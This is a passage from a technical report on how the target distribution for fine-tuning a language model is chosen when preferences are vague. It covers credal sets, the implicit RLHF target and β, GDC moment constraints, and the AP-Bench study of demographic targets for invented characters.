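### Averaging over the set

The engineer could take all the targets into account by giving each a weight and minimising the average divergence. Suppose she gives the targets of 60% and 95% a weight of one half each. Under the forward KL, the part of the average that depends on the policy is

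−0.775 ln q − 0.225 ln(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = 0.775, the ordinary average of the two shares. Under the reverse KL, setting the derivative to zero gives

ln[q/(1−q)] = ½ ln(0.60/0.40) + ½ ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 1.675

so q ≈ 0.842. Here the engineer has averaged the logarithms of the odds, and the distance between 90% and 95% counts for more on that scale than the distance between 60% and 65%.

Nobody gave her the weights. If she spreads them evenly over all shares from 60% to 95%, the forward KL still gives 77.5%, but the reverse KL result falls from 84.2% to 79.5%. Whether a spread is even depends on how she describes the range, so an even spread isn't neutral. She could describe the same range by saying that one answer in N should be long, with N between 2.5 and 20. An even spread over N gives an average of 88.1% short answers, and the forward KL would have its minimum there. The Stanford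 Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general argument of this form by Jacob Chandler. If an even distribution over X expresses ignorance about X, it cannot also express ignorance about 1/X, although X and 1/X describe the same quantity.

The worst-case rule implicitly weights the targets. Its forward-KL answer of 79.5% is the same as the averaged answer with weights of about 44% on the lower target and 56% on the higher one. For the reverse KL, the equivalent weights are about 57% on the lower target and 43% on the higher one.

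Averaging can also destroy a property that everyone wants. Suppose two managers want the length of an answer to be independent of its tone. One wants a third of the answers to be short and a third to be formal, and the other wants two thirds of each. In the average of their targets, half the answers are short and half are formal. If length and tone were independent, a quarter of the answers would be both, but the share is 5/18, or about 28%. The numbers come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about combining the beliefs of a group. A policy that minimises the average forward KL would reproduce this unwanted link. Minimising the average reverse KL would keep length and tone independent, because averaging the logarithms of the probabilities preserves independence.

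### Sets of probabilities and incomplete preferences

Philosophers and statisticians use the term *credal set* for a set of probability distributions that takes the place of a single one. They developed the idea to represent beliefs, as part of a theory of *imprecise probability*. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides might represent their belief with every probability of heads from 0 to 1, instead of settling on one half. The encyclopedia describes such a set as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion.

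An admissible set has the same mathematical form, but it may contain no correct share. To prove their theoretical guarantees, Wang and Chau assume that each set contains the true distribution of labels. The equivalent assumption for the chatbot makes sense only if the company has a definite share in mind.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, "between 60% and 95%" is exact but unspecific, "about 80%" is specific but vague, and "mostly" is both vague and unspecific. The philosopher Isaac Levi also distinguished a number that is hidden from one that doesn't exist. In a passage that the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes, he says that refusing to name a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't justify one. A company could likewise decide, after careful thought, not to fix a share.

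Decision theorists have also compared rules for acting on such a set. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives the example of a player who must choose one of six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. The worst-case rule selects a bet that always pays 2.35, although it is not the best bet for any probability in the range. A bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads has a higher expected value if the probability of heads is below about 41%, and one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails has a higher expected value if it is above 35%. A more permissive rule, *E-admissibility*, keeps every bet that is best for at least one probability in the range, which leaves three of the six.

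For the chatbot, E-admissibility keeps every share from 60% to 95%, since each is best for the target equal to it, and rejects all others, so the engineer still has to choose among those that remain. Troffaes points out that this rule leaves fewer options as the set of probabilities shrinks, whereas the worst-case rule usually returns a single option even in complete ignorance. If the company gave no instruction about length, so that every share from 0% to 100% was admissible, the worst-case rule with the forward KL would still return 50%, so a single number from that rule doesn't show that anyone expressed a preference for it.

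When the targets disagree about policies A and B, the company's preference between them may be *incomplete*, just as the story writer's preference between 70% and 90% adults might be. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the encyclopedia quotes, describes indifference as a judgement that two options are equally good, which an undecided person has not made. The nearest-target objective gives both policies a score of zero, so it represents the company as indifferent. If the company were indifferent, a version of policy A with slightly fewer spelling mistakes would break the tie, but an undecided company might still have no preference between that version and policy B.

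The company must release some chatbot, but that single choice cannot show whether it prefers the one it releases. People also choose when they are undecided, sometimes by tossing a coin.

### When the edges are vague too

The engineer could hardly defend a lower limit of exactly 60% against someone who proposed 59%. *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* (Rinard, 2017) makes this objection to credal sets. Few people have an exact probability in mind for finding a four-leaf clover tomorrow. An interval meant to avoid that false precision still needs an exact upper end, and 0.0001, 0.00009 and 0.000121 all seem as arbitrary as a single probability.

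The edges can have a large effect on the objective. If the engineer moves the upper limit from 95% to 99%, the recommended shares of short answers change as follows:

| Objective | Set from 60% to 95% | Set from 60% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest target | anything in the set | anything in the set |
| Worst case, reverse KL | 81.9% | 88.0% |
| Worst case, forward KL | 79.5% | 82.9% |
| Worst case, log loss | 60% | 60% |
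| Average of the two ends, reverse KL | 84.2% | 92.4% |
| Average of the two ends, forward KL | 77.5% | 79.5% |

In the fifth row, a change of four points at the edge moves the recommendation by about eight.

The engineer might respond by allowing a set of possible sets, or by giving each share a degree of admissibility, like the membership curves that psychologists draw for words such as "likely". Rinard argues that each solution of this kind brings back a sharp boundary at a higher level, a problem called *higher-order vagueness*. With degrees, for instance, there must be an exact point at which a share no longer fully fits "mostly". Averaging over the possible sets would end the regress, but it would produce a single set of weights, and she would again have to justify exact numbers.

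Rinard concludes that we can't sort every number into those that clearly fit and those that don't, however many categories we add in between. She acknowledges that this conclusion would require a non-classical logic, which she does not develop. The encyclopedia, more practically, recommends a model only as complicated as its use demands. For example, calculating the tides requires including the moon's gravity, but aiming a cannon does not. By that standard, the engineer can stop refining the edges when small changes to them no longer affect her decision.

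### What every admissible target supports

Some conclusions hold for every target in the set. The KL divergence grows as the policy's share of short answers moves away from the target's, so a policy with 60% short answers is closer than one with 50% to every target from 60% to 95%. Training should therefore raise a share of 50% and, by the same reasoning, lower a share of 98%. All the objectives above are consistent with these conclusions, because if one policy is at least as close as another to every target, its smallest, largest and average distances cannot be greater.

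For any two different shares inside the set, which one is better depends on the target, because each is better when the target equals it. An inadmissible policy can also be closer to a target than an admissible one. A policy with 55% short answers is outside the set, but its reverse KL from the 60% target is only 0.005, compared with 0.226 for policy B, which is inside it.

Rinard's earlier paper, *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015), builds a general theory on agreement of this kind. It borrows from *supervaluationism*, an account of vagueness which holds that a statement is definitely true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. On this account, "50% is too few" is definitely true of the chatbot, while "policy B is better than policy A" is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

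Elga has objected that rules for imprecise probabilities permit foolish sequences of choices. In his example, someone knows they will be offered two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Either bet might be bad on its own, so refusing it seems permissible, but accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Other philosophers replied that at least one imprecise decision rule forbids refusing both, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. A similar problem can arise with the chatbot. An engineer could replace the improved version of policy A with policy B, and later replace policy B with the original policy A. Each step is permissible if the company is undecided between A and B, but together they bring back the spelling mistakes. She can prevent this by comparing each new version with all the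 earlier ones as well as the current one.

Agreement among the targets can also be misleading. Every distribution in the set contains an exact share of short answers, so the claim that the company wants an exact share is true on all of them, even though the set was used because that claim might be false. Rinard (2017) deals with this by discarding any claim that something exists unless the members of the set agree on a single example of it. The distributions do not all contain the same share of short answers, so this rule discards the claim that the company wants an exact share.

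She also proposes a more modest use of an interval, which is only to rule out the values outside it. Several intervals can then be accurate at once, and the engineer does not have to find the narrowest. The engineer could choose a range as wide as 50% to 99%, as long as every share outside it is clearly wrong. She could not then judge a policy with 55% short answers, but she could still say that a policy with 45% should give more of them, without deciding exactly where "mostly" begins.

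## Where does the target come from when nobody states one?

Engineers seldom train a model with a whole set of targets, because the usual methods need a single one. When nobody supplies it, they build it from the base model, often without noticing. They multiply the base model's probability for each text by a factor that reflects some preference. In RLHF this factor comes from a reward, and in the method of Khalifa and colleagues it comes from a required average for some feature of the text. In both cases, the base model determines whatever the preference doesn't specify.

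### The target inside RLHF

In RLHF, the judgements behind the reward model are usually comparisons, in which annotators see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then train the policy to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖a)

where r(x) is the reward model's score for the text x, E is again the average over the policy's texts, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from a. In practice, a is usually a pretrained model that developers have already fine-tuned on example replies.

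Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, derived the target that this objective implies by rewriting it as a divergence. With the averages written as sums,

J(π) = Σ π(x) [r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x))]

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log [π(x) / (a(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

The products a(x) exp(r(x)/β) are positive but don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a distribution:

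p(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = −β KL(π‖p) + β log Z

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL from p. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same p by calculus and describes it as the base policy "exponentially tilted" by the reward. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the result also holds when x is everything a model writes while working through a problem.

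Adding ten points to every reward leaves the target p unchanged, because the extra factor cancels when we divide by the normalizing constant Z. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Korbak and colleagues call β a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning". They add that p can't be chosen freely, since it must take this one form.

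### What a 75% preference turns into

The scale of the rewards usually comes from the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that annotators prefer reply A to reply B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If people choose reply A over reply B in 75% of comparisons, then exp(r(A)) is three times exp(r(B)), and the rewards differ by ln 3, about 1.10. If A and B are the only possible replies, the odds of A in the target are its odds in the base model multiplied by 3^(1/β).

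| β | Target share of A, base model gives A 50% | Target share of A, base model gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.7% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 99.985% |

The annotators' choices are the same in every cell, and nobody asked for any of these shares. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the bottom row is the realistic one. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one reply, and the target at β = 0.1 gives that reply 99.9999% of the probability.

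The annotators judged which of two replies was better, not how often each should appear, so matching their figure does not make the 75% at β = 1 the correct answer. Some researchers hold that the best policy has no randomness at all.

The 75% could also mean either that every annotator finds the replies close and picks A three times out of four, or that three quarters of the annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) shows that a single reward model fitted to such a divided group converges on the weighted average of its members' preferences, so the reward gap is ln 3 in both cases. A target with 99.998% A would hardly bother annotators who found the replies close, but it would almost never give a quarter of the divided group the reply they prefer.

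Slocum and colleagues also worry about choices that people don't care about, such as which of two synonyms to use. They write that the optimal RLHF policy would pick one of the words nearly all the time. An exact tie wouldn't cause this, because equal rewards preserve the base model's proportions, but a small imbalance can be enough. If annotators choose one synonym 52% of the time and the base model uses both equally, that word's target share is 69% at β = 0.1 and 99.97% at β = 0.01.

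### How developers choose β

Developers don't usually choose β by asking how often anyone wants a given kind of reply. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes β as a temperature that controls the strength of the reward signal, and says the divergence penalty is there to prevent overoptimisation, in which the policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tests a relatively large β of 0.04 on mathematical reasoning. Training took longer to collapse but reached much lower accuracy, which the paper treats as a drawback of the penalty. Stability and accuracy are sensible grounds for choosing a training setting, but they are unrelated to whether a user who said "mostly" meant 75% or 90%.

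The penalty may not preserve the base model's variety. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty is a reverse KL, which does little to stop the policy from dropping texts that the base model would have produced. Suppose the base model writes ten stories with equal probability. A policy that writes only one of them has a reverse KL of ln 10, about 2.3, so at β = 0.1 it loses 0.23 reward points. If annotators prefer that story to each of the others about 56% of the time, a policy that writes only that story scores as well as the unchanged base model. The best policy writes it about 59% of the time.

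Training can also lose variety that the target would have kept. Khalifa and colleagues trained one GPT-2 policy with a KL penalty and a yes-or-no reward for texts that a classifier judged "very positive". In 10,000 texts drawn from the policy, one sentence thanking supporters of journalism appeared 4,418 times and another sentence appeared 3,560 times. Because the reward was yes-or-no, the target contained positive texts in the base model's proportions. The policy therefore missed its target, which is a failure of inference rather than modelling.

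### Stating an average and keeping everything else

In Khalifa and colleagues' *Generation with Distributional Control* (GDC), an engineer sets one or more moment constraints, which fix the average value of a feature across the model's texts. For example, to have half the texts mention a woman, the engineer requires a feature φ, which is 1 if a text mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, to average 0.5. GDC then chooses as its target p the distribution that meets the constraints with the smallest KL(p‖a), the divergence from the base model a averaged over texts drawn from p.

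Suppose that the base model mentions a woman in 10% of its texts. Any distribution with 50% consists of an even mixture of texts that mention a woman and texts that don't. Its divergence from the base model is the sum of a part that depends only on the change from 10% to 50% and a part that depends on how the proportions have changed within each group. The first part is the same for every distribution that meets the requirement. The other is zero only when both groups keep the base model's internal proportions, so the closest distribution just rescales the two groups:

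p(x) ∝ a(x) exp(λ φ(x))

The odds have to rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so exp(λ) = 9 and λ = ln 9, about 2.20. After normalisation, every text that mentions a woman is five times as probable as before, and every other text is five ninths as probable. If 60% of the women in the base model's texts were singers, that share stays at 60%.

With several features, the exponent becomes a sum of terms λφ, one for each. The general theorem, which Khalifa and colleagues take from information geometry, also shows that there is only one such distribution whenever the requirements are consistent. For any distribution c that meets them,

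KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a)

so any c other than p is farther from the base model, by exactly its distance from p.

With many features, an engineer cannot find the values of λ by hand. GDC draws a large sample of texts from the base model, gives each text the weight exp(λφ), and adjusts λ until the weighted average of each feature is close to its required value. If one text in ten has a feature and the required average is one half, that text must have as much weight as the other nine combined. The method requires no texts from the target, but the sample must contain enough texts with each feature for the estimate to be reliable.

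The GDC target has the same form as the RLHF target, with λφ(x) in place of r(x)/β. A reward of one point for mentioning a woman, with β = 1/ln 9 ≈ 0.455, would define the same 50% target. So with a KL penalty, even a fixed score per text can make 50% the best share. But to find this β, the developers would have to know that they wanted 50%. In RLHF, they set β and get whatever share results, whereas in GDC they state the share and calculate λ.

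Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, concludes that distribution matching is strictly more general than RLHF. Yet RLHF can target any distribution p that gives every text some probability, using the reward β log(p(x)/a(x)). But only someone who already has p can write down that reward.

### Balancing GPT-2's biographies

Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC in 2020 on a version of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women. In one experiment they required 50%, and in another they set shares for four professional fields at once.

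| Biographies about | Before | Required | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The paper's discussion gives slightly different figures for some of these, such as 35.6% for women. The paper also combines the 50% requirement with a requirement that every biography be about a particular field. When the field was sports, 92.9% of the biographies were about sports and 31.9% were about women. For science, which the base model rarely wrote about, the figures were 74.7% and 28.8%.

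Every share moved in the right direction, but the largest changes fell well short. Most of the shortfall probably came from training, because the researchers stopped it while results in their other experiments were still improving. Some may have come from the target, because they stopped adjusting λ once the squared error was below 0.01, which allows an error of up to ten percentage points for a single share. The target for women could therefore have been as low as 40%. These are old results on a small model, so they are weak evidence of how closely a current model could match a stated share.

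The researchers chose the 50% requirement themselves, and whether fictional scientists should match the actual share of women in science is a separate question. But they had to write the figure down, so readers can disagree with it.

### A loose request gets the smallest permitted change

GDC needs exact averages, but its rule for choosing a target also works with an inequality. Suppose that an editor asks for a woman in at least 40% of texts, and the base model includes one in 10%. For a target share s, the smallest possible divergence from the base model is

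s ln(s/0.1) + (1 − s) ln[(1 − s)/0.9]

The divergence is 0.311 at 40%, 0.511 at 50% and 0.751 at 60%, and keeps rising to 2.303 at 100%. The closest permitted distribution therefore has exactly 40%, with λ = ln 6.

The nearest-target objective has the same result for any request the base model doesn't already meet as it did for the chatbot. The author who wanted "mostly" adult characters would do worse. If "mostly" means more than half, and the base model writes fewer adults than that, there is no closest distribution, because 50.1% adults is closer to the base model than 51%, and 50.01% is closer still. In practice she would get a majority too small to notice.

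People often use "at least" for the lowest figure they would tolerate. An editor who says "at least 40%" may hope for 50% and object to 35%. The least-change rule treats the minimum as the goal, so it always resolves the vagueness in favour of the model's earlier behaviour. If the base model is already at 45%, the rule changes nothing, even if the editor made the request because 45% seemed too low.

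### Neither starting point is neutral

The rule extends the *maximum entropy principle*, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. That principle selects the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the known constraints. Khalifa and colleagues point out that GDC reduces to this principle if the base model is uniform, giving every text the same probability. Maximum entropy seems neutral because it adds no pattern beyond what the constraints require.

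But as in Elga's toothpaste example, the result depends on the categories. Suppose that 80% of characters must be adults, and she sorts characters into children, women and men. The maximum entropy distribution has 20% children, 40% women and 40% men. If she splits the women into younger and older, without changing her preferences about women or men, each of the three adult categories gets a third of the 80%. Women then make up 53.3% of all characters and men 26.7%.

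Treating each possible text as its own category would avoid this choice but would again lead to random strings. This is one reason to start from a base model. Khalifa and colleagues say researchers often judge fluency by closeness to the pretrained model, because open-ended writing has no correct text to compare with.

A base model also solves the problem with categories. If its outputs are 20% women, 30% men and 50% children, the closest distribution with 80% adults has 32% women and 48% men. Splitting the women into younger and older doesn't change these totals, because the two new categories share the 32% in the base model's proportions.

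The 32% still reflects a ratio of women to men that the engineer inherited from the base model. A model fine-tuned on office stories would start with different proportions from one fine-tuned on fairy tales, so the same instruction would lead to different targets.

Keeping the base model's proportions within each group can change proportions that nobody mentioned. Suppose that 10% of a model's biographies are about women, and that athletes make up 30% of the men and 10% of the women. Athletes are then 28% of everyone. Once GDC raises the share of women to 50%, athletes fall to 20%. The engineer could add a requirement to keep them at 28%, but she would have to think of it first. Staying as close as possible to the base model is a reasonable default for grammar and general knowledge, but for the kinds of people who appear in a text, it's a decision to keep whatever the training data produced.

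### Methods that state their target

In several recent methods, the target is explicit. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as minimising an f-divergence between the policy and the RLHF target. The framework includes *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on the annotators' comparisons without a separate reward model. In this report's terms, DPO corresponds to the forward KL and a related method, EXO, to the reverse KL. The paper uses the two names the other way round.

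Many data sets record only which reply won, without reward scores. Han and colleagues then treat the winner as preferred with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the developer picks. With ε = 0.01, each recorded choice counts as a 99% preference, whether the annotator hesitated or was certain. If β = 0.1 and the base model gives both replies equal probability, the target odds are about 10^20 to one in favor of the winner.

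Their best variant had a win rate of up to 45.3%, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark in which a language model judges answers. This is evidence that the choice of divergence affects the quality of individual answers. Such a benchmark can't show whether the target had the right proportions, and the paper takes the target's form from RLHF.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects to that form. It argues that proofs of convergence for RLHF are circular, because they show that training reaches the optimum of the RLHF objective without explaining why anybody should want that optimum. It also describes a dilemma in choosing β. As developers collect more comparisons, they should reduce β to rely less on the base model. But as β approaches zero, the policy converges to a single reply, and if β stays fixed, the policy remains tied to the base model however much data there is.

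The paper instead assumes that an ideal model π* exists and that people's preferences reveal its probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = π*(A)^γ / [π*(A)^γ + π*(B)^γ]

Under this assumption, the target doesn't depend on the base model. The paper derives three training objectives from it and proves that their forward KL from π* shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proofs require that the policy can represent π* and that the comparisons cover enough of the replies π* would give. In a small simulation, RLHF's error levelled off above zero, while the new method's error kept falling.

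The new objectives did slightly better than their established counterparts at summarising online posts. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the new method's summaries to human-written ones 84.0% of the time, compared with 82.0% for RLHF. This gap is small, since results varied by about one point between training runs, and the paper claims only that the new objectives are competitive.

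The weak point for a vague preference is γ, which the developer sets, typically between 0 and 1. If annotators prefer A 75% of the time, the ideal model gives A a share of 75% when γ = 1, 90% when γ = 0.5 and 99.998% when γ = 0.1. RLHF gives the same shares for the same values of β when the base model is equally likely to produce A and B. All three ideal models predict the same comparisons, so no amount of comparison data can tell them apart. Convergence to π* is guaranteed once someone has chosen γ, but that choice largely determines how varied π* is.

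Another option is to take the target directly from the data. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) aims at the distribution of the replies that annotators preferred. It calls this the "true human preference" but adds that the term doesn't mean a preference all humans share. The distribution also depends on which replies the annotators saw. Suppose a model produces two types of reply, A and B, equally often and draws both replies in each pair independently, and annotators prefer A in three quarters of the mixed pairs. A quarter of the pairs contain only A and half are mixed, so 62.5% of the preferred replies are A. If the model produced A only 10% of the time, that share would be 14.5%, even with the same annotator taste.

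*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the target so that each outcome appears in proportion to its reward. A KL penalty then moves the policy from these proportions towards the base model's, and is no longer needed to prevent collapse. Rewards of 3 and 1 give shares of 75% and 25%, but adding 100 to both rewards changes the shares to 50.5% and 49.5%. In RLHF, this addition would make no difference. Proportional shares make sense only if zero reward has a definite meaning, as it does when the reward counts correct answers.

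*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) keeps a penalty but applies it to changes in the target distribution, on the grounds that an ordinary KL penalty also holds back the reward. On several sets of mathematics problems, this gave better results than an ordinary penalty of similar strength. The distribution it protects still comes from the original model.

### Separating variety from closeness

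Slocum and colleagues trace the extreme shares in RLHF to the fact that β does two jobs. Like any KL divergence, the penalty is a cross-entropy minus an entropy:

KL(π‖a) = H(π, a) − H(π)

Here the cross-entropy H(π, a) measures how improbable the policy's texts are under the base model, and the entropy H(π) measures how varied they are. A small β therefore weakens the pull towards the base model and the reward for variety together. Their method, *Soft Preference Learning*, gives each its own weight:

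J(π) = E[r(x)] + α H(π) − β H(π, a)

Setting α equal to β gives back RLHF. Otherwise the target is

p(x) ∝ a(x)^(β/α) exp(r(x)/α)

One objective in *Beyond RLHF* adds an entropy bonus of weight γ to the usual KL penalty, which gives the same formula with α = β + γ.

At α = 1 and with an even base model, each reply appears as often as the share of people who prefer it, so A gets 75%. Slocum and colleagues call this proportional representation. Their opening example is a question about the best way to reduce income inequality, with four answers favoured by 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people. They suggest that a model should ideally reflect this range of views instead of giving the most popular answer 99% of the time.

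That aim is plausible for questions of opinion, but less so when disagreement comes from mistakes. Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons in which they note that annotators disagreed 37% of the time. They say much of this disagreement is probably random error. Reproducing errors in proportion helps nobody, and they accept that some overweighting of the majority can be useful in that case.

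Proportional shares cause another problem when the outcomes are whole texts. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula raises the base model's probabilities to the power 0.1. A text that was a million times as probable as another with the same reward becomes only about four times as probable. This flattening makes rare names, plots and mistakes more common. In the experiments, quality fell as α rose, and the method worked best somewhere between ordinary preference learning and α = 1.

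Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, with DPO and with their own method, which produced more varied output. In the two DPO stories they print about a doctor and a relative, both doctors are named Amelia, while the new method produced an Alanna and an Emma. Across nine combinations of quality and variety measures, the new method offered a better trade-off than raising the DPO model's temperature. It also beat DPO by 10% on the hardest problems in a set of grade-school mathematics questions when the model had 128 attempts, but DPO did better on easy and medium problems. So α, like β, is a setting that developers tune to the task, though its effect on variety is easier to predict.

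The methods disagree widely even when the annotators' choices are identical. In this table, they prefer A to B 75% of the time:

| Method | Target share of A, base model gives A 50% | Target share of A, base model gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 99.998% | 99.985% |
| Alignment as distribution learning, γ = 0.5 | 90% | 90% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 75% | 70.7% |
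| Distribution of preferred replies | 62.5% | 14.5% |

For the last row, the pairs come from the base model. More comparisons would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not help anyone choose a row.

Entropy bonuses also cannot aim for a specific mix of outputs, such as 80% short answers and 20% long ones. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *MaD-RL* that a bonus or a higher temperature can only push a model towards a uniform distribution, and only over tokens. Their method sorts outputs into categories and trains the model with rewards that depend on how the categories' shares compare with a specified target. A developer can use it to ask for the 80/20 split directly, but has to supply both the categories and the percentages.

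## Which population should invented characters resemble?

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Should Be Generated?* that official statistics alone do not settle what share of a developer's invented characters should be women. They had each of six language models invent a chief executive in the United States 30 times. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were coded as women. Even the lowest figure is unlikely to be due to chance, because a model that wrote women half the time would produce 23 or more in 30 attempts only about 0.3% of the time.

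How far off these shares are depends on the standard. Women are 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and equal shares for women and men would mean 50.0%. The models write too many women by all three standards, but a model that wrote 40% women would have too many by the first and too few by the other two. An evaluator could also hold that invented people needn't match any proportion.

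Zheng and colleagues call this the *missing-target problem*. When a prompt leaves gender open, some proportion of the characters will be women, but nothing in the prompt, the outputs or the available data determines what that proportion should be. In their terms, a *reference* is a record of what some population looks like. A *comparator* is any distribution that an evaluator compares with the model's output, and it becomes a *target* when she adopts it as the standard for a stated purpose. The 33.0% is a reference whether or not anyone uses it, but an evaluator who makes it a target needs a reason why invented chief executives should resemble real ones.

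### Measuring the distance

With only 30 characters per prompt, a model will often produce none from a small group, and the forward KL from the target is then infinite. Zheng and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint m:

JSD₂(q, p) = ½ KL(q‖m) + ½ KL(p‖m), where m = ½(q + p)

Here q contains the model's shares, p contains the comparator's, and the logarithms have base 2. The largest possible score is 1, for distributions with no category in common. (The version that Go and colleagues use has natural logarithms and no halves, which makes every score about 1.39 times as large.)

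For the lowest and highest shares of women among the chief executives, the formula gives:

| Women among the characters | Compared with job holders (33.0%) | Compared with residents (49.8%) | Compared with equal shares (50.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.146 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| 100% | 0.462 | 0.313 | 0.311 |

An evaluator who accepts scores up to 0.1 will pass the model with 77% women if she compares it with residents but fail it if she compares it with job holders.

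The square root of this divergence satisfies the triangle inequality, so changing the comparator cannot change a model's square-root score by more than the distance between the two comparators. For job holders and residents, that distance is 0.145. The square roots of the scores in the bottom row are 0.680 and 0.559, a difference of 0.121. When several targets remain defensible after scrutiny, Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores across them, as an engineer could do with an admissible set.

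### From a statistic to a target

The paper splits the justification of a target into four commitments, each relying on the ones before it. The evaluator first states what she is assessing, for what use, and what counts as one output. Zheng and colleagues assess the main characters that a model invents over many runs, for ordinary fiction set in the present. An invented person has no true gender or religion, so no single character can be an error, and the assessment concerns who gets to appear in the role at all.

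She then has to decide which population the characters should resemble and defend that choice. The candidates include the country's residents, its citizens, the intended audience, speakers of the language and people who hold the job.

The evaluator also needs a rule for setting each group's share of the characters. If every person counts equally, each group's share matches its share of the population. Giving every category an equal share favours members of small groups. It also makes the result depend on how finely the evaluator divides the categories, as happened when the maximum entropy principle was applied to women and men.

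Finally, she chooses a data source and a way to match words in the texts to the source's categories. If she cannot defend her answer at any stage, she should stop without setting a target. Zheng and colleagues follow this rule, and for China they score only gender.

A general aim such as "increase minority visibility" is not specific enough for these steps. Suppose a group makes up 10% of residents. The instruction doesn't specify whether the group's share of characters should rise to 15% or 30%, or which other groups' shares should fall. Zheng and colleagues do not oppose such corrections, but they point out that many different targets fit the phrase.

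### What AP-Bench found

AP-Bench applies these steps to 51,840 English texts that six current models wrote in July 2026. The prompts combined 12 geographic contexts with six roles: doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner. Half asked for a short story and half for a description of a character, with 30 runs of each combination.

When the prompts did not mention demographic attributes, the models rarely stated a character's race, religion or sexual orientation. The main results therefore come from prompts that required the model to state all three, plus gender, without suggesting values. Zheng and colleagues compared the answers with the resident population and averaged the scores for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. They reported gender separately because the texts describe gender while the population statistics record sex.

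The average divergence ranged from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. Even a perfectly matched model would score about 0.03 with samples this small, so sampling error explains little of the divergence.

Sexual orientation contributed the most, with scores from 0.776 to 0.933, compared with 0.231 to 0.344 for religion. In the places the benchmark scored for orientation, 94% to 98% of the population is heterosexual. Three models scored above 0.9, and since this divergence can't exceed the total variation distance, at most about a tenth of their characters can have been heterosexual on average.

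Part of this may be due to the prompt, because asking a model to state a character's orientation may make it more likely to choose an unusual one. In a separate experiment, asking for one attribute at a time produced different distributions from asking for all four together. The scores therefore don't describe what the models do when a user just asks for a story. The language of the prompt also affected the results in a pilot with one DeepSeek model, where 68.4% of the characters were women when the prompts were in English and 43.2% when they were in Chinese.

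Zheng and colleagues then kept the texts the same and replaced each population target with equal shares for every category. The score for a combination of place, role, format and attribute changed by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model. That is about three times the gap between the best and worst models' overall scores. With pass marks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the weighted comparisons switched between pass and fail.

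Equal shares are an extreme alternative, especially for religion. The data for Egypt have seven religious categories, and 95% of residents are Muslim. Equal shares would make one Egyptian character in seven Muslim, one in seven Hindu and one in seven Jewish. But even moving the targets 20% of the way towards equal shares reversed the order of some models.

Zheng and colleagues do not conclude that a model with a score of 0.606 is unfair. That conclusion would also require that distance from a fully justified target measures unfairness and that their target is close enough to the justified one. They have not ruled out every other way of constructing a target, and adding more texts would not do so.

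### Residents or job holders?

The argument for using residents depends on how to read the prompt. In "a CEO in the United States", Zheng and colleagues read the place as the society the fiction represents and the role as what one of its members does. If a model almost never gives the role to some group of residents, that exclusion needs a justification. Zheng and colleagues also presume that people count equally unless someone defends a relevant difference. The argument is the same for every job, so nurses, cleaners and chief executives all get the same target.

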